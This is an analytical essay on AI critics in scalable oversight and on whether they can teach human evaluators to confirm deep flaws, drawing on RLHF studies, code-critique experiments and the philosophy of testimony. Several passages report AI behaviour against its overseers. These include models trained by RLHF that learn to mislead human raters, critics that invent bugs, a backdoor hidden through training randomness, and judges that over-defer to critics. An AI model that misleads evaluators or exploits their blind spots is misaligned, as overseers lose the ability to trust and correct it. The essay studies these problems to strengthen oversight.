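# Can an AI critic teach human evaluators enough to confirm deep flaws?

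## AI critics, human evaluators and deep flaws

An AI critic is an AI system that looks for flaws in another AI system's output and reports them to a human evaluator, who then judges whether the output is correct, better than an alternative, or fit to use. Critics are one tool of scalable oversight (which some researchers call "amplified oversight"), the search for methods that help people supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Critics work best when the evaluator can see that a flaw is real as soon as the critic points it out. But an evaluator who lacks the ideas needed to understand a flaw cannot tell a true report of it from a false one. The critic would have to teach those ideas first, and whether it can is an open question.

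### Why people give the verdict

Developers rely on human verdicts because much of what they want from a model has no automatic test. A simple program can check whether a chess move is legal, but not whether a summary is fair or a safety argument is sound. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns human judgement into a training signal. People compare a model's outputs, and developers train a second model to predict which outputs people will prefer. They then adjust the first model until its outputs score well on that prediction. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that people preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), training still often relies on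 human feedback or on AI feedback as a substitute, although human labels are expensive and machine labels are brittle. People also rate finished models, monitor models in use, and approve the code and research that AI systems produce.

All of this depends on judging being easier than making, as it usually is. Jan Leike's essay on OpenAI's strategy, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, gives academic peer review as an example. A paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write. Four reviewers might spend a total of 12 hours on it, yet reviewing committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. Two committees can agree and still be wrong, though, if they share a blind spot. Leike also lists exceptions, such as nutritional supplements. Buyers cannot tell good pills from useless ones without a laboratory, and low-quality products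 often flood the market.

Evaluators' mistakes can distort what a model learns as well as add noise to the ratings, because training pushes the model towards whatever wins approval and does not discourage errors that evaluators miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this with ten engineering and computer science students, who had ten minutes to judge each program a model wrote and could run their own tests. A pilot had shown that such evaluators write about 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated this by rewarding the model when a program passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. After training, the students approved the programs 14.3 percentage points more often, though the programs were barely more often correct, and the students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The models were small and the time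 limit was short, so the size of the effect may not carry over to an unhurried expert, but the pressure to win approval comes from the training and not from the time limit.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect the same pressure when AI systems carry out safety research. They argue that the errors that survive training will be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. They add that some of the AI systems' arguments may rest on concepts that people cannot understand at all.

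### What a critic is meant to add

OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) says that an assistant to evaluators should point out flaws, help people understand what is going on, and answer their questions. So teaching was part of the plan from early on, even if the models OpenAI trained at the time mostly pointed out flaws. An Alignment Forum post with the same title describes AI help in noticing subtle problems as a critical step in the most realistic plans for aligning powerful systems.

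Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets a high target for human feedback given with help. The feedback should be as good as if the person understood all of the system's reasons for an output and had unlimited ability to reflect on it. The paper's example is a legal contract of several thousand pages. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify all of it, but a critic can pick out a few faulty lines, and a person can quickly judge whether those lines serve the client's purpose.

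That saving depends on the critic's help being simpler to judge than the original work. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) makes this assumption explicit and notes that verifying a bug is easier than finding one. The clearest examples are the paper's artificial tasks. In one, a model has to assign true or false to a set of variables so that every clause of a logical formula holds, and a critique names one clause that fails. An evaluator can check that critique by looking up three values.

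The assumption can fail outside such tasks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* acknowledges that raters may find it hard to tell whether a critique is accurate, and it proposes more AI assistance as the remedy. One version is debate, in which two copies of an AI system try to expose flaws in each other's output before a human judge. Debate narrows what the judge has to decide, but a person still has to make the final judgment.

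### Three reasons for missing a flaw

An evaluator may miss a flaw because they looked in the wrong place, ran out of time, or lacked the ideas needed to see it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) found similar reasons why paid code reviewers overlooked bugs that AI critics caught. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes per task. The researchers attributed most of the gap to short reviews, then to missing domain knowledge (of particular Python libraries, for instance), and then to bugs that were hard to spot.

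Lack of time is the most pressing reason for AI companies now. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and they expect the volume of work to overwhelm human oversight long before the work becomes too hard for experts to understand. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) also distinguishes an agent that acts faster than a person can review from one that works outside the reviewer's expertise. Adding reviewers or hours would help only with the problem of speed.

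A pointing critique gives the location of the flaw and relies on what the evaluator already knows. One example in the Alignment Forum post concerns a summary, misleading on purpose, in which soldiers come to take away the mother of a character named Yafa. The model's critique was that they took her father. Any reader with the story at hand can find the passage and see who is right. The critique has cured the problem of where to look, and it has eased the problem of time, because one passage is quicker to read than a whole story. (It only eases it. A critic that sends 500 such remarks a day creates a queue of its own.)

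Pointing out a flaw doesn't help evaluators who lack the concepts needed to understand it. McAleese and colleagues show a program that should open files only if they are inside a folder named "/safedir". The program checks whether the file's path starts with those characters, and the critic objects that an attacker could get around this with a similarly named folder or a symlink. Most people can follow the point about names once they notice that "/safedir2" also starts with "/safedir". To follow the point about symlinks, they need to know that a symlink is an entry in one folder that leads to a file somewhere else. Someone who doesn't know this can't check that objection by rereading the line.

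A deep flaw is one that a given evaluator cannot confirm, even after a critic points it out, because the evaluator lacks ideas needed to check it. To confirm a flaw is to reach a correct verdict on the critic's claim for reasons that would have led to the opposite verdict if the claim were false. The evaluator need not be able to do the work being judged. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) states that oversight has to be reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning under assessment. But a correct verdict alone is not enough, since an evaluator who accepts every objection will be right whenever the critic is.

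Depth is relative to the evaluator. The symlink flaw is shallow for a systems programmer and deep for a lawyer, until the lawyer learns what a symlink is. Depth also has little to do with how hard a flaw is to find. One bad clause in a contract of several thousand pages is well hidden, but a lawyer may confirm it in a minute. Leike describes the opposite kind of flaw, a backdoor planted in a model by controlling only the randomness in its training. An evaluator who does not know this is possible will miss the flaw in the training code. Even if a critic pointed to the line that sets the random numbers, the evaluator would see nothing odd in it, because most training code has a line like that.

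### Novelty and rigour in funded projects

Suppose a research funder asks an AI system whether novel research is less rigorous than other research. The system analyses the projects the funder has paid for. Half of the novel projects are rigorous, compared with all of the others. In its report, the system concludes that novelty harms rigour and advises the funder to favour less novel work.

The percentages are right and the conclusion is wrong. In this imagined world novelty and rigour are independent. A proposal has a probability of 1/2 of being novel and a probability of 1/2 of being rigorous, and knowing whether it has one quality is no guide to whether it has the other. The funder pays for every proposal that has at least one of them. Out of 400 proposals, the expected numbers are these:

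| | Rigorous | Not rigorous |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 100 (funded) | 100 (funded) |
| Not novel | 100 (funded) | 100 (rejected) |

Among the 300 funded projects, 200 are novel, and 100 of those are rigorous. The other 100 are all rigorous, because proposals that were neither novel nor rigorous were not funded. The probability of being rigorous is therefore (1/4) ÷ (1/2) = 1/2 for a funded novel project and (1/4) ÷ (1/4) = 1 for a funded project without novelty. When the 100 rejected proposals are included, half of the 200 proposals without novelty are rigorous, the same share as among the novel ones. The correlation between novelty and rigor is zero across all 400 proposals and −0.5 across the 300 funded ones. This negative correlation comes entirely from the selection, so applicants who gave up novelty would not become more rigorous.

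The evaluator is an official at the funder who is comfortable with percentages but has never come across the idea that selection can create a correlation. A pointing critique might read, "The analysis covers only funded projects." She can check this in the report's first paragraph, but she cannot see why it matters. If she marks the report down anyway, she is taking the critic's word for it. She would have treated the objection "The analysis covers only projects from the spring rounds" the same way. That could be just as true, but if the spring and autumn rounds attract the same mix of proposals and apply the same rule, it would be no reason to doubt a comparison between novel and other work. So although her verdict on the funded-only objection is correct, she has not confirmed that covering only funded projects is a flaw.

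An explanatory critique also tries to teach the ideas needed to see why the flaw is a flaw. It might run like this:

> The funder paid for any proposal that was novel or rigorous, so a funded project that is not novel must be rigorous, while a novel one may or may not be. Whenever a filter lets things through for either of two qualities, those qualities will look opposed among the things that pass, even if they are unrelated.

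If she learns the lesson, she can tell the two objections apart, because the funding decision depended on novelty and rigour, while the season did not.

A critic could also skip the lesson and give the evaluator the four-cell table and the records behind it. She counts 100 rigorous proposals out of 200 in each row and sees that the difference has gone. She needs division and some assurance that the table matches the funder's files, which she can get by checking a sample of them. She can test this evidence directly, with less effort than the lesson takes, but it may leave her no better prepared for the same mistake in another report.

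The mistake is real. McElreath gives a similar example in *The Haunted DAG & The Causal Terror*, a chapter of a statistics textbook, where newsworthy studies will look less trustworthy than dull ones if the people who review grants and papers care about both qualities. Researchers also disagree about a current case. Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, reviewed how top performers in science, music, sport and chess got there. Rutgers' *What Happens to Early Youth Sport Stars?* summarizes this line of research as finding that world-class adult performance goes with less practice in the performer's own discipline and slower early progress. *Studying the Best Can Mislead* counters that selection alone can produce such patterns when researchers study only those who succeeded. It supports this with simulations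 and with data that follow chess players and athletes over time. If specialists can disagree over where the effect occurs, an official who has never heard of it will get little help from a critique that only points to the flaw.

### What follows if teaching fails

Critics are sometimes wrong, and those of McAleese and colleagues sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. An evaluator who cannot confirm an objection has three poor options. She can believe the critic, which leaves the verdict to the critic; ignore the objection, which may let a real flaw through; or reject any work that has an unresolved objection against it. Leike recommends something close to the third option for code that depends on a claim the model cannot support with evidence, which is to throw the code out and accept the loss. But if evaluators applied this rule to objections, a critic would be able to block any work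 by making one up.

Training can make matters worse, since critics learn from human ratings too, and raters without a known answer would favour whichever critique sounded most convincing. McAleese and colleagues had contractors rank critiques and trained their critic to write the kind that ranked highly. Knowing that contractors might struggle to validate obscure claims, they had each one plant bugs in the code and write an explanation of them before ranking the critiques, which gave the contractor a known answer to compare with. This is a sensible fix for shallow flaws, but a contractor who can plant a bug and explain it already has the ideas needed to understand it, so flaws that are deep for that contractor do not enter the data this way.

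*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that a rater who gets the answer and a persuasive explanation may always defer to the assistant, which could cancel the benefit of having a human rater. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) saw this kind of over-reliance among people checking facts with an AI assistant.

Some deference to the critic may be acceptable. OpenAI said in 2022 that it hoped for assistants that people could eventually trust with all of the cognitive labour of evaluation, leaving people to communicate their preferences. Bodkin and colleagues, by contrast, call approval without comprehension meaningless. That seems too strong as a general rule, since patients consent to operations they could not explain and their consent still counts for something. But such approval does not by itself show that the evaluator's verdict is correct.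 If she cannot confirm deep flaws, her verdicts on them are only as reliable as the critic, and the case for relying on it needs other evidence, such as its record on flaws that people could check. When someone else has the ideas she lacks, that person can audit the critic for her. If a flaw depends on ideas nobody has yet, people would have to take the critic's word for it unless the critic can teach them those ideas or find evidence they can assess without them.

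## What it means for a critique to have taught someone

After reading an explanatory critique, the official at the research funder agrees that the report on novelty and rigour is flawed. She may only be taking the critic's word for it, or she may find its argument convincing. She may have learned to carry out one check that exposes the flaw, or she may understand why selecting projects for either of two qualities makes those qualities look opposed. Her verdict on this report is correct in all four cases, so we would have to test her on a different report to tell them apart.

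### Changing the case

Suppose a second funder receives 400 proposals, half of them novel, and picks 200 by lottery. Of the 200 novel proposals, 80 are rigorous, compared with 120 of the 200 others. Because the lottery ignores both novelty and rigour, the funded projects should show about the same gap, with 40 rigorous projects among 100 novel ones and 60 among 100 others. An AI system analyses the funded projects and correctly concludes that novel proposals are less often rigorous. The critic objects, as before, that the analysis covers only funded projects. This time that is not a flaw, because a lottery gives a fair sample of all the proposals.

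An official who takes the critic's word accepts the objection both times.

If the argument persuaded her, she is a little better protected, because she would reject an objection that came with no argument. But she remembers only that the first funder's choices made its projects misleading. When the critic argues that any selected group gives a distorted picture, this sounds to her like the same argument, so she agrees again. She could not say which step of the original argument depended on the funding rule.

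An official who has learned a check asks for all 400 proposals and counts. She finds 40% of the novel proposals rigorous and 60% of the others, the same gap as in the report, and she rejects the objection. On the first report, the same count made the gap disappear. So she can confirm the real flaw and dismiss the false one without understanding either, as long as she has the records. If the second funder has deleted the losing proposals, she has nothing to count. (A cruder check would serve her worse. If she had learned to mark down any report that leaves out rejected proposals, she would get the lottery case wrong.)

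An official who understands the flaw asks how the funder chose its projects. When she hears that the funder held a lottery, she drops the objection without needing any records. The table shows what each official does when the critic raises the objection. It is correct to accept the objection in the original case and reject it in both lottery cases.

| What the official relies on | Original report | Lottery, full records | Lottery, losing proposals deleted |
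|---|---|---|---|
| The critic's word | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| A persuasive argument | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| One check | Accepts | Rejects | Cannot tell |
| Understanding | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |

Understanding a critique also helps her spot similar mistakes that no critic has pointed out. Suppose a publisher accepts manuscripts that are well written or have a famous author, and someone who has read only its published books concludes that fame makes people write worse. An official who understood the first critique has a good chance of recognising the mistake, but counting rigorous proposals would not have prepared her for it.

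### Whether understanding can be passed on

Philosophers call learning something from another person's word "testimony". They agree that testimony can pass on knowledge, as when a tourist asks a stranger for directions and comes to know where the tower is. They disagree about whether it can also pass on understanding, which is what an explanatory critique is meant to convey.

Alison Hills argues that testimony is not a good way to acquire understanding. Kenneth Boyd's *Testifying Understanding* (2015) sets out her account of understanding before replying to that view. For Hills, someone who grasps how a reason bears on a conclusion must "have that relationship under your control". They can follow another person's explanation of why something is so and explain it in their own words. They can also infer the result from the reason and the reason from the result, both in this case and in similar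 ones. On this account, the official should expect the misleading pattern when she knows the first funder's rule, and suspect a rule of that kind when she sees the pattern. The publisher tests whether she can do this on new material.

Hearing about an ability does not give someone the ability. In *On Understanding and Testimony*, Malfatti (2019) gives the example of a person who sits by the pool and believes everything an instructor says about backstroke, but still has to get in and practise. Linda Zagzebski, whom Boyd quotes, says that a good teacher can sometimes recreate the conditions that produce understanding, but that nobody can pass on the understanding itself. If this is right, an explanatory critique can only help evaluators reach an understanding through their own work.

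Boyd replies that sometimes the hearer has almost nothing left to do. For example, a baseball pitcher deliberately lets a strong batter walk to first base, and a spectator who knows the game but not this tactic asks why. On hearing that the batter is dangerous and the next one is weak, the spectator understands at once, because the new information fits with connections they already grasp. Similarly, an experienced boxer may need only one sentence about how left-handed opponents differ. Boyd describes this kind of understanding as easy for a particular person, and argues that testimony can supply it directly. He concedes that when something is hard for the hearer, testimony may supply only the groundwork.

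That concession matters a great deal for critics, because in Boyd's favourable cases the hearer already has the connections and lacks one fact, which is roughly when a pointing critique is enough. With a deep flaw, Boyd's reply helps only if the critic can divide the missing ideas into steps, each easy for someone who has taken the one before. This looks feasible for the official, who already understands percentages and the word "or". It looks much less feasible for teaching a layperson why Russell's paradox is a reason to reject naive set theory, which is one of Boyd's examples of hard understanding. Even with the proof, the layperson still has to grasp how its parts relate to one another and to the wider debate.

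Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, attacks the argument from abilities at a different point. The argument works only if understanding consists at least partly of abilities, and Hazlett thinks these abilities result from understanding. For example, people can predict what a climate policy would do because they understand why the climate is changing. Philosophers also accept that testimony can transmit knowledge, even though it cannot transmit every ability that comes with knowledge. Hazlett also doubts that every ability takes practice. The chef Jacques Pépin teaches people to judge how well done meat is by comparing its firmness with that of the muscle below the thumb, which tightens as the thumb touches each finger in turn. Listeners can do this the first time they try. The example has some force against Hills, but Pépin's listeners gain something closer to a single check than to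 understanding, because they could judge a steak without knowing why cooking makes it firmer.

Hazlett points out, more usefully for critics, that explaining involves more than making a series of statements. Explanations often use comparisons and analogies, and the hearer can ask questions and raise objections. An evaluator who can question an AI critic may therefore learn more than one who reads a single paragraph.

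Hills and Hazlett disagree about whether the abilities are part of understanding or follow from it, but both views imply that someone who understands should have them. This justifies testing an evaluator on new cases, whoever is right about testimony.

### When a true explanation fails and a false one fits

Malfatti explains why some explanations work and others do not. On this account, a person's beliefs form a web of pieces of information and the relations between them. The person understands a fact by rearranging the web until the fact fits, which means that they could have expected it from their other beliefs, it contradicts none of them, and it has a place among them. An explanation helps only if the person hearing it finds it intelligible and credible.

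In one of Malfatti's cases, borrowed from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Victor Gijsbers, an angel tells Isaac Newton in a dream that gravity is not a force but an effect of the curvature of space-time. Newton believes this because he trusts the angel completely. But he lacks the mathematics to do anything with the statement, and it contradicts much of what he has good reason to think. He has accepted a correct answer from a perfectly reliable source, yet he understands gravity no better than before. An evaluator who accepts a critic's objection to a technical proof could easily be in the same position.

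The account also explains why understanding can require people to give up a belief. In another of Malfatti's examples, someone follows Newton's theory perfectly but is committed to a view of nature that rules out action at a distance. Malfatti would not credit this person with understanding gravitation until they revise that view. The official could have a similar difficulty if she believed that funded projects are the best ones and therefore the right guide to how research works. She might follow every step of the argument about filters and still see no reason to care about the rejected projects.

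Malfatti (2019) argues in *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?* that people can learn a theory without believing it. The main example is a science teacher who privately denies that humans are changing the climate, but who reads the scientific reports and explains the mainstream theory faithfully. Malfatti argues that students can come to understand climate change from a teacher who does not understand it, as long as the teacher understands the theory. So an AI critic might teach well even if nobody can settle what it believes. But an evaluator could resemble the teacher, and explain the critic's idea correctly but still approve the flawed report. A test of what the evaluator has learned should therefore cover verdicts as well as explanations.

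False explanations can fit too. Malfatti imagines a beginner in astronomy who is puzzled that some planets seem to reverse direction. Someone explains that these planets travel on small circles while they circle the Earth. The beginner can understand the explanation, it contradicts nothing they know, and the puzzle goes away. They probably feel that it now makes sense, but the planets do not move that way. Hazlett notes that easy understanding often comes without this feeling, so neither the feeling nor its absence is a reliable sign of whether someone understands.

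Malfatti hesitates to adopt the obvious remedy of saying that only a true explanation can give understanding, because the philosopher Catherine Elgin has pointed out that good science uses models everyone knows to be false in some respects. The ideal gas model treats molecules as having no size, yet it helps people understand how pressure, volume and temperature are related. Malfatti suggests testing beliefs against experience and against the views of other people, especially experts. Both tests are sensible for everyday learning, but comparing beliefs with experts' views helps little when a flaw depends on ideas no expert has yet, which is when people would most need a critic to teach them.

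### A measurable definition

Machine learning has a definition of successful teaching that avoids most of these disputes. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) describes Donald Michie's 1988 distinction between weak, strong and ultra-strong machine learning. A weak system gets better at a task with more data but cannot explain what it has learned. A strong system also expresses what it has learned in symbols that people can interpret. An ultra-strong system helps people perform better on new cases than they would have after learning by themselves.

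Ai and colleagues use a formula for the size of that improvement, E_ex = τ_ex − τ_h. Written out in full, it is:

E_ex(D, H, M(E)) = τ_ex(D, H₂, M(E)) − τ_h(D, H₁, E)

The symbols have these meanings, with the funder's reports as an illustration:

- D is the task, treated as a function that gives the right output for each input. An input could be a report together with an objection, and the output whether the objection is sound.
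- E is a set of examples, each an input with its right output.
- M is the machine, and M(E) is what it produces from the examples, in this case an explanation.
- H is the population of people who might learn the task. H₁ and H₂ are two separate groups, drawn from it at random and similar in size.
- τ_h is the average score of H₁ on new inputs, after a brief study of the examples alone.
- τ_ex is the average score of H₂ on new inputs, after a brief study of the machine's explanation.

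Neither group can look at its study material during the test. An official who must judge new reports without the critic cannot score well by deferring to it. Ai and colleagues call a machine ultra-strong only if E_ex is positive and suitable statistical tests support that result.

The comparison group is needed because people can learn from examples and practice without any explanation. Suppose officials judge 50% of objections correctly before any study and 72% after reading the critic's explanation, a gain of 22 percentage points. If similar officials reach 60% by studying examples alone, E_ex is only 0.12. If they reach 75%, E_ex is −0.03, and the officials would have done better without the critic. Random assignment matters because otherwise one group might contain more people who already knew some statistics. Including a comparison group can change the conclusion. In Ai and colleagues'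 own trial, explanations written by language models gave no advantage over self-study.

An overseer needs to look at τ_ex as well as the difference, E_ex, which measures only teaching. A rise from 30% to 45% would be a large effect, but on a yes-or-no question the taught evaluators would still do worse than a coin toss. Both scores are averages, so a good result for the group does not show that a particular evaluator has learned anything.

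The choice of new cases matters even more. If every test report had the same flaw as the first one, an official could get full marks by accepting every objection about funded projects. The lottery case would reveal that she was using that rule, but it would not reveal every mistake. Suppose the critic had told her, falsely, that cautious staff at the first funder turned away many novel proposals that were rigorous. She would reach the right verdict on the original report, and also on the lottery, since cautious staff have no influence on a random draw. But if a third funder used a computer program that accepts every proposal that is novel or rigorous, she would approve an analysis as misleading as the first because no cautious staff were involved. A good transfer test needs cases on which the true explanation and the plausible false ones lead to different verdicts, and someone has to know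 the right answers without relying on the critic.

### The argument for teaching critics

The hope that an AI critic can teach people enough to confirm deep flaws rests on six premises:

1. The critic can put the flaw into terms that the evaluator can learn.
2. The evaluator can learn the missing ideas in the time available.
3. The evaluator can hold those ideas together while using them to judge the work.
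4. The evaluator will give up beliefs that conflict with them.
5. Right and wrong explanations lead a taught evaluator to different verdicts.
6. Someone can tell whether the teaching worked.

An official may reach one correct verdict without any of these premises, simply by believing a critic that is right. For the verdict to come from the teaching, she has to receive the ideas in terms she can learn, have time to learn them, keep them in mind together and let go of whatever contradicts them. Even then, she might have accepted a false explanation just as readily, so confirming the flaw also requires the fifth premise.

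The premises are in tension. A critic can make an explanation easier to learn by dividing it into smaller steps, but more steps take more time and give the evaluator more to keep in mind. A critic can also make an idea easier to accept by fitting it to what the evaluator already believes, but this works equally well for a false explanation.

A reliable procedure needs the first five premises to hold across many evaluators and many flaws. If each one holds in 90% of the cases in which the earlier ones hold, all five will hold in only about 59% of cases (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). The procedure could still be useful if someone could tell which lessons had succeeded. A developer could then discard the verdicts of evaluators who had not learned, and the failures would mainly waste time.

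Teaching could be reliable without anyone being able to tell. The developer would then have no good reason to rely on it, and could not know which verdicts to throw out when it failed.

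## What experiments with AI critics and human judges have measured

Most experiments with AI critics measure how many flaws human judges find or how often their verdicts are right. Both measures can improve without the judges learning anything, so interpreting each study requires knowing what its judges already knew and whether they ever had to work without the critic.

### Critiques of summaries and code

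In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, people looked for flaws in summaries that each covered one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. The passages were mostly short stories, encyclopaedia entries and news articles. People who saw a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. Some summaries were deliberately misleading, and people with critiques found the intended flaws 50% more often.

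Most of the flaws that the assisted group reported came directly from the model. For every 100 flaws an unassisted person listed, an assisted person listed about 150, of which roughly 100 came from the model and 50 were their own. The critiques replaced some of the search, but these figures give no evidence that people became better at searching.

The flaws were also shallow for most readers. In one example, a narrator describes a quiet king who does all the work himself, and the passage ends by naming him "Minecraft Steve". The summary describes the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that it should mention a video game. Anyone who has heard of Minecraft can confirm this at once, and other readers only need to be told that it is a video game.

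Saunders and colleagues also compared the flaws a model can detect with those it can explain. They trained the same model to answer yes or no to whether a summary had a flaw, and to describe the flaw in writing. They found no clear sign that the written critiques caught up with the yes-or-no answers as the models got larger, and concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they leave out of their critiques. The models date from 2022, so the size of the gap today is uncertain, but a critic with such a gap could teach human evaluators little about the flaws it detects but can't explain.

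McAleese and colleagues tested critiques of code rather than summaries. Contractors preferred critiques written by their model, CriticGPT, to those written by other contractors in 63% of cases when the code contained naturally occurring errors, and in more than 80% when it contained planted bugs. One planted bug was in a program that should create several separate empty lists. The altered program creates one list and refers to it several times, so a change made through one reference appears in all of them. A contractor explained the bug in only two sentences, and a programmer who doubted the explanation could check it by running the code.

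Longer critiques tended to contain more invented bugs. The researchers therefore put CriticGPT's comments into contractors' draft reviews and let the contractors edit them. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added their own. The finished reviews caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and contained fewer invented ones.

The contractors rejected false claims and kept true ones, which is good evidence that people can confirm some flaws. But they were experienced Python programmers who could run the code and consult reference manuals, so they could check many claims without learning a new idea. They also agreed with one another more when grading critiques if they had a description of the real bug.

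### Judges who do not know the subject

An influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues seemed to show that people could supervise a model on difficult questions by talking to it. People who talked to the model answered more questions correctly than either people or the model alone. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) re-examined the transcripts and found that, on a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to a right answer and 5.6 in those that led to a wrong one. People did best when they did not talk to the model. The researchers suggest that many participants answered on their own when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they did not.

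A person and a model can score higher together than either does alone, even if the person never checks the model's answers. Suppose she knows the answers to 40% of the questions, and the model is right 70% of the time, whether or not she knows the answer. If she uses her own answers where she has them and the model's everywhere else, she scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 82%, which is 12 points more than the model alone. If the model is right 95% of the time, the same strategy scores 97%, a gain of only two points. There is no gain if the model already correctly answers every question she knows.

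The transcripts do not prove that this happened. People probably talk longer about questions they find hard, which would produce the same pattern even if talking helped. Recchia and colleagues also found no such pattern in the other half of the data, where people answered questions about long stories they had no time to read in full. But the earlier gains could plausibly have come from prior knowledge rather than learning.

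The team then ran two experiments in which prior knowledge would help little. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the paper, describes the first experiment in detail. The 192 participants each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, whose initial answer was right on three of them, and spent about seven minutes on each question. Half the participants first read arguments the model had written for both answers.

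The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they gave their own estimate, read an answer by GPT-4 and spent about 20 minutes researching it online without AI. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Half of them also received six questions, written by the same model, to guide them in checking its answer. Neither experiment found an overall advantage for the extra help.

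| Help given | People's accuracy | Model's accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 69% | 75% |
| Conversation and arguments for both answers | 73% | 75% |
| Model's answer and online research | 74% | 75% |
| Model's answer, online research and guiding questions | 73% | 75% |

In the first experiment, people were right 55% of the time before they talked to the model and more often afterward. But they would have done at least as well by always accepting its initial answer.

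When the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than people who had not, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. However, those who had read both also moved less towards the model's answer in general. The researchers had predicted that the two arguments would make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they found no significant evidence of this. People who had read both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities overall, with an average Brier score (a measure of error on which lower is better) of 0.376, compared with 0.329 for the others. Reading both sides seems to have made people more sceptical of the model whether it was right or wrong.

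Recchia and colleagues also read the 72 conversations in which the model's initial answer was wrong but the person reached the right one. In 20 of them, the model had changed its mind and argued for the right answer. Four people had apparently entered the opposite of what they meant, one already knew the answer, one broke the rules by asking an outside source, and six had learned nothing useful. In the other 40, people got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from several replies, or did both. This takes some skill, but spotting a contradiction only checks the model's consistency and requires no understanding of surgery or contract law.

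In the second experiment, online research raised people's confidence in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though by less than when it was right. Many took finding no contradiction as support. One participant, who had understood only parts of a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". People who were given the guiding questions moved just as far towards wrong answers as the others did, and less far towards right ones.

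Lay people may still be able to learn enough to judge such answers, because the help they got in this experiment was limited. Experts looked at the guiding questions for the 12 answers that the model got wrong and thought that, on average, only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Among the questions the model had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. People learned from the questions what to look up, but they had to make sense of what they found on their own, and the model never explained what was wrong with its answer. Recchia and colleagues therefore did not test a critique that explains the flaw. They did show that 20 minutes, a search engine and some guiding questions are not enough to make people better judges than someone who always agrees with the model.

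### Experts who read an AI critique

Even experts can encounter deep flaws. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) asked 45 scientists to assess AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. One scientist had written a paper that a review mentioned, and could confirm the review's claim about it from memory. But three criticisms of a single paper received the same comment: "I am not an expert in this analysis procedure, but this critique seems reasonable." All three may be correct, but the comment shows only that they sounded right to someone who could not check them.

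*EduPanel* (2026) measured how often experts notice errors made by an AI judge that rates teaching videos. The researchers planted errors in some of the judge's output. Experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and to 10% of the correct output, so they could tell good output from bad to some extent. They revised 21% of their own ratings after seeing incorrect output and 17% after seeing correct output.

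A small study of peer review shows how a critique can bring evaluators' ratings closer together without making them more accurate. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) gave four people a critique by ChatGPT 5.1 of a paper that a machine-learning conference had rejected. The paper was about getting around the safety training of language models. Three of the evaluators were researchers in AI security or machine learning, and the fourth was a doctoral student in language model security. They rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the conference's reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8.

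Only two of the four participants opened the paper. All four found the task easier than an ordinary review, and three thought it improved the quality of their work. The fourth, who had read the paper, worried that the critique itself could be biased. Wang and colleagues suggest that the critique may have anchored everyone's judgement near the borderline. One paper is not enough to tell, especially since nobody knows its correct rating. But people who rely on the same critique are likely to miss the same flaws, so their agreement is weak evidence that the critique is right.

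### Models as judges

Researchers often use language models in place of human judges because models are cheaper and can judge thousands of cases. Results from these model judges can show when a critique helps a weaker judge at all, but they do not show what people would do.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested whether a critic could help a weaker model label a stronger model's answers as right or wrong, so that developers could use the labels in training. The tasks were programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. In three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, adding a critic raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points, compared with giving the judge only a defence of the answer. In the other two, the critic made no difference.

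In the three pairings where the critic helped, it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested its claims. For example, the critic could name an input on which a program fails, and the judge could then work through that input. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once the critic had spoken, tending to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it. A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the judge never needed to learn a new concept to test a failing input. Even so, the result suggests that a critic can weaken oversight if its presence leads the judge to stop checking.

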